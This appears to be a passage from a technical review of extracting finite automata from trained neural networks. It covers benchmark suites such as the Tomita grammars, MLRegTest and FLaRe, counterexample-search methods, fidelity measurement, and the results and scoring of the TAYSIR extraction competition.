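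All the networks in these experiments were recurrent. L* could use a transformer to label strings in the same way. Clustering and the counterexample search of Weiss and colleagues would need changes because both rely on a state vector that the network carries from one symbol to the next.

The seven grammars are still a useful first test. Their automata have at most five states and ten transitions, so a method that cannot recover them from a well-trained network is unlikely to work on anything larger. Success is harder to interpret, because an extracted DFA can match the grammar without matching the network. The GRU that Weiss and colleagues trained on grammar 6 mislabelled 0.06 per cent of its development strings, yet L* returned the exact DFA for grammar 6. That DFA disagrees with the network on every string that the network mislabels.

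## Larger artificial language suites

A method that recovers all seven Tomita grammars may still fail on a DFA with twenty states or an alphabet of sixty-four letters. Since 2018, researchers have built larger collections of regular languages, some by generating DFAs at random and others by choosing languages from different classes. They have mostly used the random DFAs to test extraction and the other collections to test how well networks learn.

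### Random machines

Weiss and colleagues followed their Tomita experiment with 54 random languages. The languages' minimal DFAs had five states over three letters, five states over five letters, or ten states over three letters. They trained two-layer GRUs and LSTMs with 50, 100 or 500 hidden units, each on its own random language. They stopped each extraction after 30 seconds and kept the last DFA that L* had proposed.

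They report that 36 of the 54 extractions recovered the target language exactly. The DFA also had as many states as the target in 36 runs, so these are presumably the same runs. The table breaks down the results, with six runs in each cell.

| Target | 50 units | 100 units | 500 units | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 states, 3 letters | 4 | 5 | 6 | 15 of 18 |
| 5 states, 5 letters | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 of 18 |
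| 10 states, 3 letters | 3 | 3 | 5 | 11 of 18 |

Adding two letters to the alphabet hurt recovery about as much as adding five states. The improvement with network size is harder to interpret. Larger networks may have learned their languages more cleanly, but they also take longer to run, so the search has less time to find a disagreement and enlarge the DFA. Seven of the 17 successes with 500-unit networks hit the time limit, compared with three of the 19 with smaller networks. In those ten runs, L* had already proposed a DFA of the right size, but the method had not finished comparing it with the network.

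The search can also stop too early. For one five-state language, it accepted a two-state DFA. The three DFAs in that group agreed with their networks on an average of about 93 per cent of random strings of length ten, so if the other two were nearly perfect, the two-state DFA agreed on about 79 per cent.

For GRUs trained on ten-state targets, Weiss and colleagues compared each extracted DFA with its network on 1,000 random strings at each of several lengths from 10 to 1,000 symbols. Average fidelity over three DFAs never fell below 99.8 per cent, so no single DFA can have scored below about 99.4 per cent. One of these DFAs nevertheless had 155 states, although its target had ten. The method distinguishes states only by strings that the network labels differently, so the extra states describe quirks of the network.

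The LSTMs did less well in one case. With 500 hidden units and ten-state targets, average fidelity was only 92 to 94 per cent.

The steady scores up to length 1,000 are weaker evidence about long strings than they seem. Most random DFAs have a string that leads to the same state from every starting state. Once the DFA has read such a string, earlier symbols no longer affect whether it accepts. A random string of 1,000 symbols almost certainly contains one near its end, so it tests little more than a string of length 50 does. Parity and grammars 5 and 6 have no such string.

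### Sixty thousand states

On the same networks, Weiss and colleagues also tried the older method of cutting each hidden unit's range into two intervals. It did not finish even when they allowed it 1,000 seconds instead of 30. The unfinished DFAs often had more than 60,000 states and could process almost none of the strings of length 1,000. On the strings they could process, their accuracy was often above 99 per cent.

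These two results are consistent if nearly every hidden vector fell into its own cell, which Weiss and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation. The smallest networks had at least 2^50 cells, so two vectors would rarely share one. The DFA would then be a tree with a separate state for each string the search has tried. There are 88,573 strings of at most ten symbols over three letters, so a tree of 60,000 states would cover strings only up to about length ten.

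Results from a shorter run, limited to 50 seconds, fit this account. For GRUs with 500 units and ten-state targets, the DFAs had about 1,200 states, close to the 1,093 strings of at most six symbols. They covered every test string of length five and none of length ten. Accuracy on the covered strings was much lower in the short run. For GRUs with 50 units and ten-state targets, the DFAs covered 16 per cent of strings of length ten and labelled 80 per cent of those correctly.

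### A network that is already an automaton

*DeepDFA* (Umili and Capobianco, 2024) avoids a separate extraction step by training a network that is close to an automaton from the start. The network keeps a row vector h of probabilities, one for each of k states, and has a matrix Tₓ for each symbol x. When it reads x, it computes h′ = h Tₓ. After the last symbol, it multiplies h by a vector of acceptance probabilities, one per state. The network is exactly a DFA if every row of every matrix has a single 1 and 0s elsewhere, and every acceptance probability is 0 or 1.

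Training pushes the matrices towards that form with a temperature, much as in Wang and Niepert's network with learned states. The temperature starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.999 after each pass through the data. With at most 200 passes it never falls below about 0.82, so growing weights presumably cause most of the sharpening. After training, Umili and Capobianco read off the DFA and minimise it. The number of states k has to be set higher than the target needs. For one 20-state target, the best results needed k of at least 70.

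They compared this network with three alternatives on random DFAs of 10, 20 and 30 states. The first applied the L* method of Weiss and colleagues to the recurrent network that did best on held-out strings. The second used no neural network, only a SAT solver (a program for logical constraint problems) that searched for the smallest DFA that fits every training string. The third, DFA-generator, was an earlier network shaped like an automaton. It averaged 87 per cent on the targets with ten states and two letters but exceeded the two-hour limit on all the larger ones, so the table omits it. Each cell gives accuracy on strings longer than those in training, followed by the average number of states. The figures for DeepDFA and L* extraction average the best five of ten runs.

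| Target states | Letters | DeepDFA | L* extraction | SAT solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 100%, 8.0 | 99.9%, 16.2 | 100%, 7.8 |
| 10 | 3 | 100%, 10.6 | 97.4%, 296.1 | 100%, 10 |
| 20 | 2 | 100%, 14.0 | 99.9%, 196.7 | 100%, 14 |
| 20 | 3 | 99.9%, 18.7 | 69.5%, 389.6 | 100%, 18.4 |
| 30 | 2 | 100%, 22.6 | 99.9%, 77.0 | out of memory |
| 30 | 3 | 100%, 28.0 | 61.7%, 372.9 | out of memory |

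The generator did not minimise its machines, so a target's listed state count can be larger than the number of states it needs. The SAT solver's results suggest that a "20-state" target over two letters needs about 14.

Extraction with L* performed poorly on automata with 20 and 30 states over three letters. The scores measure accuracy rather than fidelity, so a low score could mean that either the network or the extraction failed. Weiss and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in their 30-second experiments by measuring fidelity.

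Averages can also hide one failed extraction among several successful ones. Umili and Capobianco report that five L* extractions on grammar 6 averaged 91.1 per cent accuracy and 170.6 states. The averages and standard deviations fit four runs that found the exact three-state DFA and one that ended with 841 states and about 56 per cent accuracy.

The SAT solver is a control that the Tomita extraction studies lacked. It found a perfectly accurate DFA of the right size for all seven grammars directly from the labelled strings, so recovering a Tomita grammar from a network does not show that the network was needed. But when Umili and Capobianco flipped 1 per cent of the training labels, the solver ran out of memory on five of the seven grammars and on every random target, while L* extraction kept roughly the accuracy it had on clean data.

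### Languages chosen by class

A random DFA rarely corresponds to a rule anyone would write down, so other suites choose languages for their formal properties. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, assembled 18 regular languages and nine that require unbounded counting. The regular ones include the Tomita grammars and a nested family called Dₙ, where D₀ contains only the empty string and Dₙ = (a Dₙ₋₁ b)* for n ≥ 1. If a is an opening bracket and b a closing one, Dₙ contains the balanced strings whose brackets nest at most n deep. Its minimal DFA has n + 2 states, one for each depth from 0 to n and a sink.

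All the Dₙ are star-free, but they differ in dot-depth, which measures how many layers of concatenation a star-free definition has to nest. Dₙ has dot-depth n, so experimenters can vary this kind of complexity systematically, while the seven Tomita grammars offer only a few isolated cases.

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained networks to predict, at every position, which symbols could come next, rather than to accept or reject whole strings. A string counted as correct only if every prediction was right. LSTMs scored 100 per cent on all 18 regular languages, including on strings longer than those in training. Small transformers generalised on grammars 1, 2 and 7, and nearly did on grammar 4, but failed on 3, 5 and 6, the ones that are not star-free. They also failed on D₂, scoring 75 per cent at training lengths and 3 per cent on longer strings.

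At training lengths, the transformers scored higher on D₁₂ (96 per cent) than on D₂, although D₁₂ has a larger automaton and greater dot-depth. This is probably because few test strings nest twelve deep, so a network that ignores the depth limit is seldom wrong. Including more complex languages in a suite doesn't test that complexity if the strings don't reach the difficult states.

*MLRegTest* is much larger, with 1,800 regular languages in 16 classes. The simplest class to describe is the strictly local languages, each defined by a finite list of forbidden substrings. Grammar 4 is one, since it forbids 000. A checker only needs to slide a window along the string and look for a forbidden substring. One pattern in the suite forbids k consecutive a's. For k = 4, it accepts caaab and rejects caaaab, and its minimal DFA has five states.

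Other classes define forbidden blocks differently. In a strictly piecewise language, the symbols of a block need not be adjacent, so forbidding aa means a string can contain at most one a. In a tier-based language, the checker ignores every symbol outside a chosen set. If the set is {a, e}, forbidding aa rules out aba but allows aea. Higher classes add conditions such as "if the string contains aa, it must also contain ab", or conditions on the number of occurrences, counted up to a threshold or modulo a fixed number, as in parity.

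The designers wrote ten patterns for each class and, for most classes, varied the block length (2, 4 or 6). Each pattern appears over alphabets of 4, 16 and 64 letters. They also ran algorithms to confirm that each language belongs to its intended class and not to a simpler one. The minimal DFAs range from 2 to 613 states, but the median is 11, only one more than in the ten-state random machines.

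They also argue against generating test languages at random, because 88 per cent of the automata they generated that way were strictly local. Their generator drew an arrow between each pair of states, for each symbol, with probability one half. A state usually had several arrows for the same symbol, so after a few symbols the machine could be in almost any state, and it accepted nearly every long string. This objection does not apply to the random DFAs in extraction studies, which have at most one arrow per state for each symbol.

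If each transition of a ten-state DFA leads to a state chosen uniformly at random, the probability that repeating a given letter produces a cycle of two or more states is 1 − 11⁹/10¹⁰, or 76 per cent. With three letters, the probability that at least one produces such a cycle is about 99 per cent. A minimal DFA with such a cycle is not star-free. Because almost all random ten-state DFAs contain these cycles, a study that uses only such DFAs cannot show how extraction handles the simpler classes.

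### Near misses as a separate test

For each language, *MLRegTest* provides training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 strings. The training strings have 20 to 29 symbols, and half of them are in the language. Four test sets separate two sources of difficulty, string length and how the strings are chosen. Short tests use the training lengths, and long tests use 31 to 50 symbols. Random tests sample accepted and rejected strings uniformly, while adversarial tests use pairs of strings one edit apart, only one of which is in the language.

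The designers weighted the choice of each letter so that every accepted string of a given length was equally likely. If a generator instead picks each next letter with equal probability, its samples can be misleading. For the language of strings over 64 letters that contain aa, it hardly ever produces aa by chance, so it usually has to place aa at the very end to keep the string in the language. A network could then pass by checking only the last two letters.

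The experiments covered 21,600 trained networks, one for each combination of language, training-set size and architecture. The table gives their average accuracy. A network that always gave the same answer would score 50 per cent on every test.

| Network | Short random | Long random | Short adversarial | Long adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 97.6% | 96.6% | 84.5% | 84.6% |
| LSTM | 94.7% | 91.1% | 74.8% | 71.3% |
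| Transformer | 96.1% | 88.1% | 75.8% | 69.0% |
| Simple recurrent | 94.8% | 85.0% | 71.4% | 66.2% |

Across all the networks, replacing random strings with near misses lowered accuracy by about 15 points, while using longer strings lowered it by about five. A network can therefore score almost perfectly on random strings and still misclassify strings near the boundary of the language.

Machine size was a poor predictor of difficulty. Its rank correlation with accuracy was only −0.10 overall, although it reached −0.50 for GRUs with the largest training set on the short adversarial tests. Modular counting mattered more, and the languages that only count occurrences modulo a prime number averaged 77 per cent accuracy, the lowest of any class. One of them is parity over 16 letters, which needs only two states. On the long adversarial test for this language, with 1,000 training strings, the GRU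 scored 99.96 per cent and the transformer 81 per cent, while the LSTM and the simple recurrent network scored at chance.

These experiments test learning. Extracting automata from the same networks would raise two problems that do not show up with the Tomita grammars. First, L* begins with the shortest strings, but these networks were trained only on strings of 20 or more symbols. Their labels for shorter strings may be arbitrary, and L* would build its first states from those labels. Second, the adversarial pairs lie on the boundary of the target language. If a network has learned a different boundary, a fidelity test needs strings near the network's own boundary.

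### Longer strings and newer tasks

Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, released FLaRe, a suite of 18 languages, seven of them regular. They argue that theory about which languages a network can recognise should be tested on networks trained to accept or reject strings, not to predict the next symbol. They trained on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of up to 500. To get strings the networks should reject, they generated half the candidates at random and the other half by making a few random edits to accepted strings.

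Their parity results show how much a score depends on whether the researchers report an average or the best run. In the test of what networks learn by default, LSTMs averaged 90 per cent and the transformer averaged 56. In a second test, which also used longer strings to select the models, the best of 40 LSTMs scored 100 per cent and the best transformer scored 60.

Each string in Cycle Navigation, another FLaRe language, lists steps around a circle of five positions and ends with a digit for the final position. The best network of every type reached 93 per cent accuracy, but all of them did poorly on strings with the right format and the wrong digit, which are what the language is meant to test. A DFA that checked only the format could therefore achieve high accuracy and fidelity without tracking the position.

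In *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026) gathered 21 regular tasks, including five Tomita grammars and the Dₙ family up to D₁₂. They trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on lengths from 41 to 500. Six of the tasks are new "prefix languages", in which the first few symbols determine the answer and the rest are irrelevant. Remembering the first four symbols over a four-letter alphabet takes 256 states. Unlike in a typical random DFA, the final state always depends on how the string began, so long strings test long memory. Simple recurrent networks averaged 85 per cent on this task and LSTMs 97.

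Some of the other scores need to be compared with a baseline. Two kinds of transformer both scored 74.3 per cent on grammar 5, with no variation between runs. If the test set balances the classes at every length where the language has any strings, a model that rejects everything would score 75 per cent on grammar 5, because the language has no strings of odd length. The same would hold for Dₙ, so the LSTMs' 82 per cent on D₁₂ would be only slightly better than rejecting everything.

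The new results also qualify the 2020 findings about small transformers. One small transformer reached 98.7 per cent on D₁₂ and another reached 100 per cent on grammar 3, although both scored 50 per cent on grammar 6. The scores are not directly comparable with the 2020 ones, because Pert and colleagues asked for one label per string, a much more lenient test than predicting every next symbol. Training on longer strings also raised the D₁₂ score of their proposed network, which merges neighbouring symbols in pairs, from 96.0 per cent to at least 99.9 per cent.

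### What the suites have in common

| Suite | Regular languages | Letters | Longest test strings | What the experiments tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss and colleagues, 2018 | 54 random | 3 or 5 | 1,000 | Extraction, by fidelity |
| Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2020 | 18 | 1 to 5 | 600 | Learning |
| *MLRegTest* | 1,800 | 4, 16 or 64 | 50 | Learning |
| Umili and Capobianco, 2024 | 30 random | 2 or 3 | 150 | Extraction, by accuracy |
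| Butoi and colleagues, 2024 | 7 | 2 to 9 | 500 | Learning |
| Pert and colleagues, 2026 | 21 | Small | 500 | Learning |

In every suite, the experimenters know the rule in advance and use it to label strings, sample accepted strings evenly, and find pairs of similar strings of which only one is accepted. The better-designed tests depend most on knowing the rule, and none of these steps is possible for a network trained on data without a known DFA.

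The alphabets are also small. Even with the 64-letter alphabet in *MLRegTest*, a language that forbids aaaa treats the other 63 letters identically. Accuracy on *MLRegTest* rose from 81 per cent with four letters to 86 with 64. In a vocabulary of words, by contrast, thousands of symbols can each affect the label differently.

The labels in these suites are almost always correct. The exceptions are small, such as the 1 per cent of labels flipped in the DeepDFA experiments and the four strings flipped in the study by Wang and colleagues. Both sets of experimenters flipped labels without regard to how hard the strings were to classify. Human labelling errors tend to cluster around ambiguous cases, where a network can learn them as if they were part of the rule.

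## Searching for strings on which network and automaton disagree

A directed search can quickly find a disagreement that random test strings miss. Weiss and colleagues' search took 1.6 seconds to find that their email network accepts 25.net, while 400 seconds of random sampling found no new counterexample.

### Two rough copies of one network

To check a DFA that L* proposes, Weiss and colleagues build a second automaton from the network's hidden vectors. They use Omlin and Giles's method, except that the regions that serve as states are not fixed in advance. If the two automata classify a string differently, at least one of them is wrong, and running the network on that string shows which.

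The search walks through the DFA and the region automaton in parallel and records which DFA state goes with which region. Suppose that L* has proposed the four-state DFA for grammar 4 (no 000), and that the hidden vectors after 0 and after 00 fall into the same region. The DFA puts these strings in different states, because adding another 0 gives 00, which it accepts, or 000, which it rejects. The region automaton must give 00 and 000 the same label, so the search runs both through the network. If the network accepts 00 and rejects 000, the DFA is right about both strings and the region is too coarse, so the method splits it. If the network accepts 000, L* uses that string as a counterexample to improve the DFA.

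The partition starts as a single region. The first split cuts the space along ten dimensions, which gives up to 1,024 regions, and each later split adds one. When several counterexamples are available, the method returns the shortest, because long ones made the DFA grow quickly without making it much more accurate elsewhere.

The walk ends when it has covered every region without a conflict. The two machines then agree with each other, but both can still differ from the network. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud keep the same scheme in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, but split regions with flat cuts, which take less computation than the curved boundaries Weiss and colleagues fit.

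### Balanced parentheses

No DFA can recognise balanced parentheses at every depth, so a DFA extracted from a network trained on them can only approximate the language more and more closely. Weiss and colleagues used an alphabet of 28 symbols, the two brackets and the letters a to z, and allowed letters anywhere in a string. They trained a GRU and an LSTM on about 44,700 strings each, nested up to 11 deep, until both networks labelled every training string correctly. They then ran L* on each network for up to 400 seconds, once with their own search for counterexamples and once with a random sampler that tried up to 1,000 strings of each length, shortest first.

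| Network | Method | Agreement on training strings | Nesting depth | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Search | 99.98% | 8 | 10 |
| GRU | Random sampling | 87.12% | 2 | 2 |
| LSTM | Search | 99.98% | 8 | 9 |
| LSTM | Random sampling | 94.19% | 3 | 3 |

The nesting depth is the greatest depth to which a proposed DFA handled brackets correctly. Almost every counterexample led L* to a DFA that handled one more level. The search found counterexamples made only of brackets, such as (()) and ((())), each in at most 14 seconds. The random sampler took 231.5 seconds to find its third counterexample for the LSTM, a 24-symbol string padded with irrelevant letters.

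The sampler is slow because nested brackets are rare in random strings. A DFA that is correct to depth 1 fails only on balanced strings with deeper nesting, which make up about one in 22,000 random seven-symbol strings over this alphabet.

The DFAs differ more than their agreement scores suggest. An automaton that tracks nesting only two levels deep still agreed with the GRU on 87 per cent of the training strings, since it rejects most unbalanced strings and accepts shallow balanced ones. Few training strings are nested more than eight deep, so a depth-8 DFA disagrees with the GRU on only about nine of the 44,700.

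The search also found that the GRU wrongly accepts a deeply nested, unbalanced string, which was the search's second-to-last counterexample. The next DFA resembled one for balanced parentheses but no longer followed the rule at any depth. k-means with up to 100 clusters did worse on both networks, producing DFAs that roughly followed the rule to depth 3 and accepted some unbalanced strings.

### Networks that looked perfect

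A string on which a proposed DFA and the network disagree may be an error by the network. For the email network, the search found seven such strings. The network was wrong on three of them (25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net), and the DFA was wrong on the other four. Without the email rule, an experimenter would see all seven as corrections to the DFA and have no sign that the network had made a mistake.

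Random sampling was unlikely to work here because a random string over this 38-symbol alphabet ends in .com or .net only about once in a million tries. The search did not produce a usable automaton either. After 178 seconds, L* proposed a 134-state DFA that did hardly better than chance on the training strings, and the run later timed out.

Another network learned strings of letters and digits in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, with repeats allowed. L* proposed the target DFA after 9.5 seconds. The search took another 85 seconds to find that the network accepts aca11, which the DFA rejects because it contains no digit above 1. With a time limit of one minute, the extraction would have returned the target DFA and appeared completely successful.

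More errors followed within seconds, but they did not follow an obvious rule, since the network accepts blw11 and rejects bzm11. After 400 seconds the DFA had 118 states and agreed with the network on every training string. The target DFA also agrees with the network on all of those strings, because the network labels them correctly. We therefore cannot use the training strings to determine which DFA describes the network better.

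### One changed symbol

Wang and colleagues also search for mislabelled strings, by making one-symbol edits to strings that the network already labels correctly. A string fails if the network mislabels any string one edit away that has the same true label. Over 30 trials with 100 strings of each class, the Elman network on grammar 3 passed for only about 4 per cent of the accepted strings but for all the rejected ones.

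This is a worst-case score, so it can be low even when errors are uncommon. A binary string of 200 symbols has 200 neighbours by substitution, 202 by insertion and one more for each run by deletion. If 300 of these have the same true label as the original string, and the network mislabels each one independently with a probability of 1 per cent, only about 5 per cent of strings would pass, although the network would be right on 99 per cent of those neighbours. The low score would show that nearly every accepted string of this length has a mislabelled neighbour, but not how common errors are.

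Wang and colleagues used the target DFA to decide which labels were correct, so their experiment tests the network rather than an extracted DFA. They point out that the same procedure tests fidelity if an extracted DFA replaces the target. If extraction from this Elman network had returned the exact grammar 3 automaton, the network and the extracted DFA would disagree on every string the network misclassified.

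### Tests built from the proposed automaton

The search by Weiss and colleagues is white-box because it reads the network's hidden vectors. Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, reports experiments, first published in 2022, that need only the network's labels and use the DFA that L* has just proposed to choose the test strings.

His main method is a randomized version of the W-method. It keeps the prefixes that lead to the DFA's states and the suffixes that tell states apart, but between them it inserts a fixed number of random strings per state instead of every string up to a given length.

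Balanced parentheses show why this helps. For a DFA that is correct to depth 2, one counterexample was ((gzbmcjin()weu)). The opening (( leads to the deepest state, the random middle contains a matched pair, and )) closes the string. A random middle of 13 symbols contains one matched pair and no other brackets about once in 23 tries. A completely random string of length 4 to 20 is balanced and at least three deep only about once in 170,000 tries.

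Muškardin compared this method with the white-box search and with random strings. He ran the white-box search with the original code by Weiss and colleagues and took the sample sizes for the random strings from Mayr and Yovine's guarantee. He trained networks with two layers of 50 units to perfect training and validation accuracy and allowed 500 seconds per extraction. The table gives the number of states in the final DFA.

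| Grammar | Target | White-box search | Random strings | Model-guided tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 25 | 46 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 44 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 32 | 4,953 |
| 6 | 3 | 11,975 | 318 | 15,084 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 33 |

Muškardin concludes that the model-guided DFAs are the most accurate because they are the largest, but does not report fidelity on fresh strings. L* adds a state only when the network's labels require one, so a larger DFA reflects more of the network's behaviour. But size does not measure agreement, as the 134-state email DFA shows. The safer conclusion is that six of the seven networks departed from their grammars, although all seven had looked perfect.

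The white-box search missed most of this. On grammar 7, which needs five states, it stopped at two, so its DFA did not match even the grammar. Random strings led to larger DFAs than the white-box search did on four grammars, so the advantage Weiss and colleagues found for their search on balanced parentheses does not carry over to short strings of 0s and 1s.

Muškardin also compared the methods more directly, by trying to refute DFAs that the other methods had accepted. In his balanced-parentheses experiment, the white-box search stopped after finding two counterexamples, and the random W-method then found another in 4.6 seconds. Testing random strings also found only two, the second after 2,163 tests. The random W-method refuted the resulting DFA in an average of 166 tests. A variant that favours arrows leading to a different state needed about seven, because only brackets change the state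 in this language. These results come from single networks that Muškardin picked as representative of repeated runs.

In a further run on grammar 3, once L* had proposed the correct five-state DFA, model-guided testing needed 1,428 strings to find a disagreement with the network, and random sampling needed 33,929. (The sample-size rule with the settings from the balanced-parentheses experiment would have stopped at 6,685, so this run must have used stricter ones.) After that, model-guided testing never needed more than 124 strings to find the next counterexample, and its DFA grew to 431 states, compared with 46 for random sampling. Each counterexample adds states around the place where the network goes wrong, and later model-guided tests start from those states.

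### Do rare counterexamples matter?

One can object that these strings rarely occur. In the grammar 3 run, random sampling needed 33,929, 20,143 and 30,111 strings to refute three successive DFAs, which suggests that each disagreed with the network on roughly one random string in 28,000. The five-state DFA therefore had a fidelity of about 99.996 per cent. For someone who wants a readable account of what the network usually does, a five-state DFA is better than one with 431 states.

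That is a good reason to keep the small DFA but a poor reason to ignore the counterexamples, because "rare" here means rare among uniformly random strings. People don't type such strings into an email form, but they do leave out the @, so 25.net may be much more common in use than in the sample. Muškardin similarly thinks sampling guarantees can give a false sense of security when the sampled strings differ from those the network will receive. Frequency matters even less if someone is trying to fool the network, since one string is enough.

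Even a huge test set can miss errors that turn up later. Weiss and colleagues cite Gorman and Sproat (2016), whose network for number normalisation made no errors on 2.2 million validation examples but occasional errors on 240,000 new ones. An error-free sample of 2.2 million limits the error rate to about 1.4 in a million, and at that rate several errors in 240,000 examples would be very unlikely. So either the new examples came from a somewhat different source, or the researchers had used the validation set to choose the network.

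The number of counterexamples a search finds does not measure how often the network and automaton disagree. A search looks wherever disagreements are easiest to find, so the number depends on the method and the time limit. Estimating the rate of disagreement requires a random sample, preferably of strings like those the network will process.

Another way to decide which rare strings matter is to specify in advance what the network must never accept. In *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), the user supplies an automaton for the permitted strings, and L* proposes DFAs for the network. The method first compares each proposal with the user's automaton, which it can do exactly. If the proposal accepts a forbidden string, the method runs that string through the network. If the network accepts it too, the string is a real violation; otherwise, L* uses it as a counterexample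 to learn from. If the proposal accepts no forbidden strings, the method compares it with the network. In the paper's experiments, this found misclassified strings faster than random sampling or extracting an automaton first and checking it afterwards.

### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds no counterexample proves only that the automaton and the network agree on the strings tested. For grammar 4, all three of Muškardin's methods stopped at the correct four-state DFA. The network may well have learned the grammar exactly, but the methods would also have stopped there if the network made errors only on strings they didn't test. On grammar 3, a budget of 1,000 model-guided tests would have missed the disagreement that appeared at test 1,428.

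Wickramasinghe and colleagues note that whether a recurrent network and a DFA are equivalent is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can correctly determine for every network whether it agrees with a given DFA on all strings.

A search that finds no disagreement proves less than a random sample of the same size that finds none. The random sample gives an upper limit on the disagreement rate for strings drawn in the same way. That limit doesn't apply to model-guided tests, because they depend on the DFA under test and change with every proposal. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) replaces an earlier search through a recurrent network's hidden states with randomly drawn trees, which restores the statistical guarantee and lets the method work for any kind of acceptor.

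An experimenter can test a search on automata with known errors before treating its failure to find a disagreement as evidence that the network and automaton agree. For a network trained on grammar 4, the test automaton could be a DFA that forbids 0000 instead of 000, or one that forbids 000 but also rejects a single long string of 1s. The experimenter would record whether the search finds a disagreement and how many tests it takes. If the search misses these known errors, its failure to find others is weak evidence that there are none.

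## The TAYSIR extraction competition

In most of the experiments so far, the same researchers trained the networks, extracted the automata and chose the test strings. In the TAYSIR competition, held in March and April 2023, the organisers trained the networks and kept the test strings secret, while outside teams submitted simpler models to stand in for the networks. The name is Arabic for "simple" and an acronym of "Transformers+RNN: Algorithms to Yield Simple and Interpretable Representations". Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues (2023) report in *TAYSIR Competition* that more than 40 teams registered and seven submitted over 700 models in total.

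### What the teams received

The 11 networks in Track 1 accept or reject strings. The 10 in Track 2 predict the next symbol, which lets them assign a probability to a whole string. The organisers picked these 21 networks from more than 10,000 they had trained.

In Track 1, networks 1 to 7 learned regular languages from *MLRegTest*. Networks 9 and 10 learned languages from Omphalos, an earlier grammar-learning contest that used context-free grammars, which can describe patterns that no DFA can, such as balanced brackets. Networks 8 and 11 learned to tell enzymes from other proteins, with each protein written as a string of amino acids. The protein dataset keeps similar sequences in the same set (training, validation or test) so that networks cannot score well just by recognising close relatives of proteins they were trained on.

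In Track 2, five networks learned from artificial probabilistic machines, two from natural language, two from biological sequences and one from software data.

Each team received the complete networks and could inspect their hidden states. It also received the validation strings, usually about a tenth of the data, but not the training strings. The stand-in could be any program that read a string and returned an answer, not only an automaton. According to TAYSIR's *User Manual* (2023), a team could submit up to 20 models a day and saw how each one scored on the hidden strings.

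This feedback let teams tune their models to the test set, but that hardly matters for networks 1 to 7. The published error rates for these networks are consistent with a test set of 100,000 strings. If a model makes no errors on that many strings, its disagreement rate is below 0.003 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Allowing for 1,000 submissions, the maximum per track, raises this limit only to 0.01 per cent.

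### How the score worked

On Track 1 the organisers measured the share of test strings on which the submitted model and the network gave different labels, which is one minus fidelity. The true labels played no part. They then combined this error rate with two measures of computing cost, and the lowest score won:

score = ½ × error rate + ¼ × (model's memory / network's memory) + ¼ × (model's CPU time / network's CPU time)

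On Track 2, the error was the mean squared difference between the two models' string probabilities, multiplied by a million so that it was large enough to affect the total.

The winners' DFA for network 1 had an error rate of 7.5 per cent and used 122 mebibytes of memory and 0.045 milliseconds. The published scores imply that the network needed about 350 mebibytes and 2.3 milliseconds. The DFA therefore scored 0.038 for error, 0.086 for memory and 0.005 for time, or 0.129 in total.

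Two-thirds of this total is memory, and almost all of the memory is overhead from MLflow, the software that ran the entries. In the organisers' own test, a model that always returned the same answer used about 120 megabytes. The organisers discovered during the contest that the overhead also depended on which library versions a team installed. The team kawa_yo used only 99 mebibytes for network 1. Saving those 23 mebibytes improved its score as much as lowering the error rate by 3.3 percentage points would have.

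The number of states hardly affected the score, because a DFA does one table look-up per symbol however many states it has. The winners' 7,708-state DFA for network 1 used 122 mebibytes, and their five-state DFA for network 5 used 120. The simplicity half of the score therefore rewards low computation and indicates very little about whether a person could read the model. Eyraud and colleagues treat reducing computation as a goal in its own right, since a replacement for the network that needs far less computing power is useful even if nobody can interpret it.

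This scoring produced some odd rankings. On networks 3, 4, 5 and 7, the top three teams made no errors, so memory and time decided the order. On networks 8 to 11, kawa_yo seems to have submitted models that ignore the string. Its error rate and that of the organisers' baseline are either identical or add up to exactly 1, as they would if each model gave one fixed answer to every string. Its models came first on network 8 and second on network 10, where its error rate was 6.8 per cent and the third-placed model, an 18,300-state DFA, had 5.2 per cent.

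In total, kawa_yo led on seven of the 11 networks in Track 1. The overall winners led on the other four and on nine of the ten in Track 2. (The organisers' text credits them with all ten, but their table puts another team first on the software network.)

### The two leading teams

Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig (2023) won the competition with the method they describe in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*. They used automata learning with model-guided tests and did not use the hidden states. *Results of Neural-Checker Toolbox in Taysir 2023 Competition* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2023) describes the second-placed entry, which combined L* with checks on random strings.

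The table gives each team's number of states and error rate, where an error is a disagreement with the network. The accuracy column shows how often the network itself was right.

| Network | Data | Network's accuracy | Winners | Second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Regular language | 99.8% | 7,708 states, 7.5% | 38,400 states, 8.4% |
| 2 | Regular language | 99.8% | 8 states, 0% | 9 states, 0% |
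| 3 | Regular language | 100% | 9 states, 0% | 10 states, 0% |
| 4 | Regular language | 99.9% | 5 states, 0% | 5 states, 0% |
| 5 | Regular language | 100% | 5 states, 0% | 6 states, 0% |
| 6 | Regular language | 99.7% | 18 states, 0.002% | 2 states, 0.001% |
| 7 | Regular language | 100% | 2 states, 0% | 2 states, 0% |
| 8 | Proteins | 73.0% | not reported, 32.7% | 1 state, 32.7% |
| 9 | Context-free | 63.9% | about 200 states, 0.7% | 33,700 states, 3.1% |
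| 10 | Context-free | 64.7% | about 1,500 states, 1.5% | 18,300 states, 5.2% |
| 11 | Proteins | 59.8% | about 500 states, 0.8% | 16,000 states, 2.2% |

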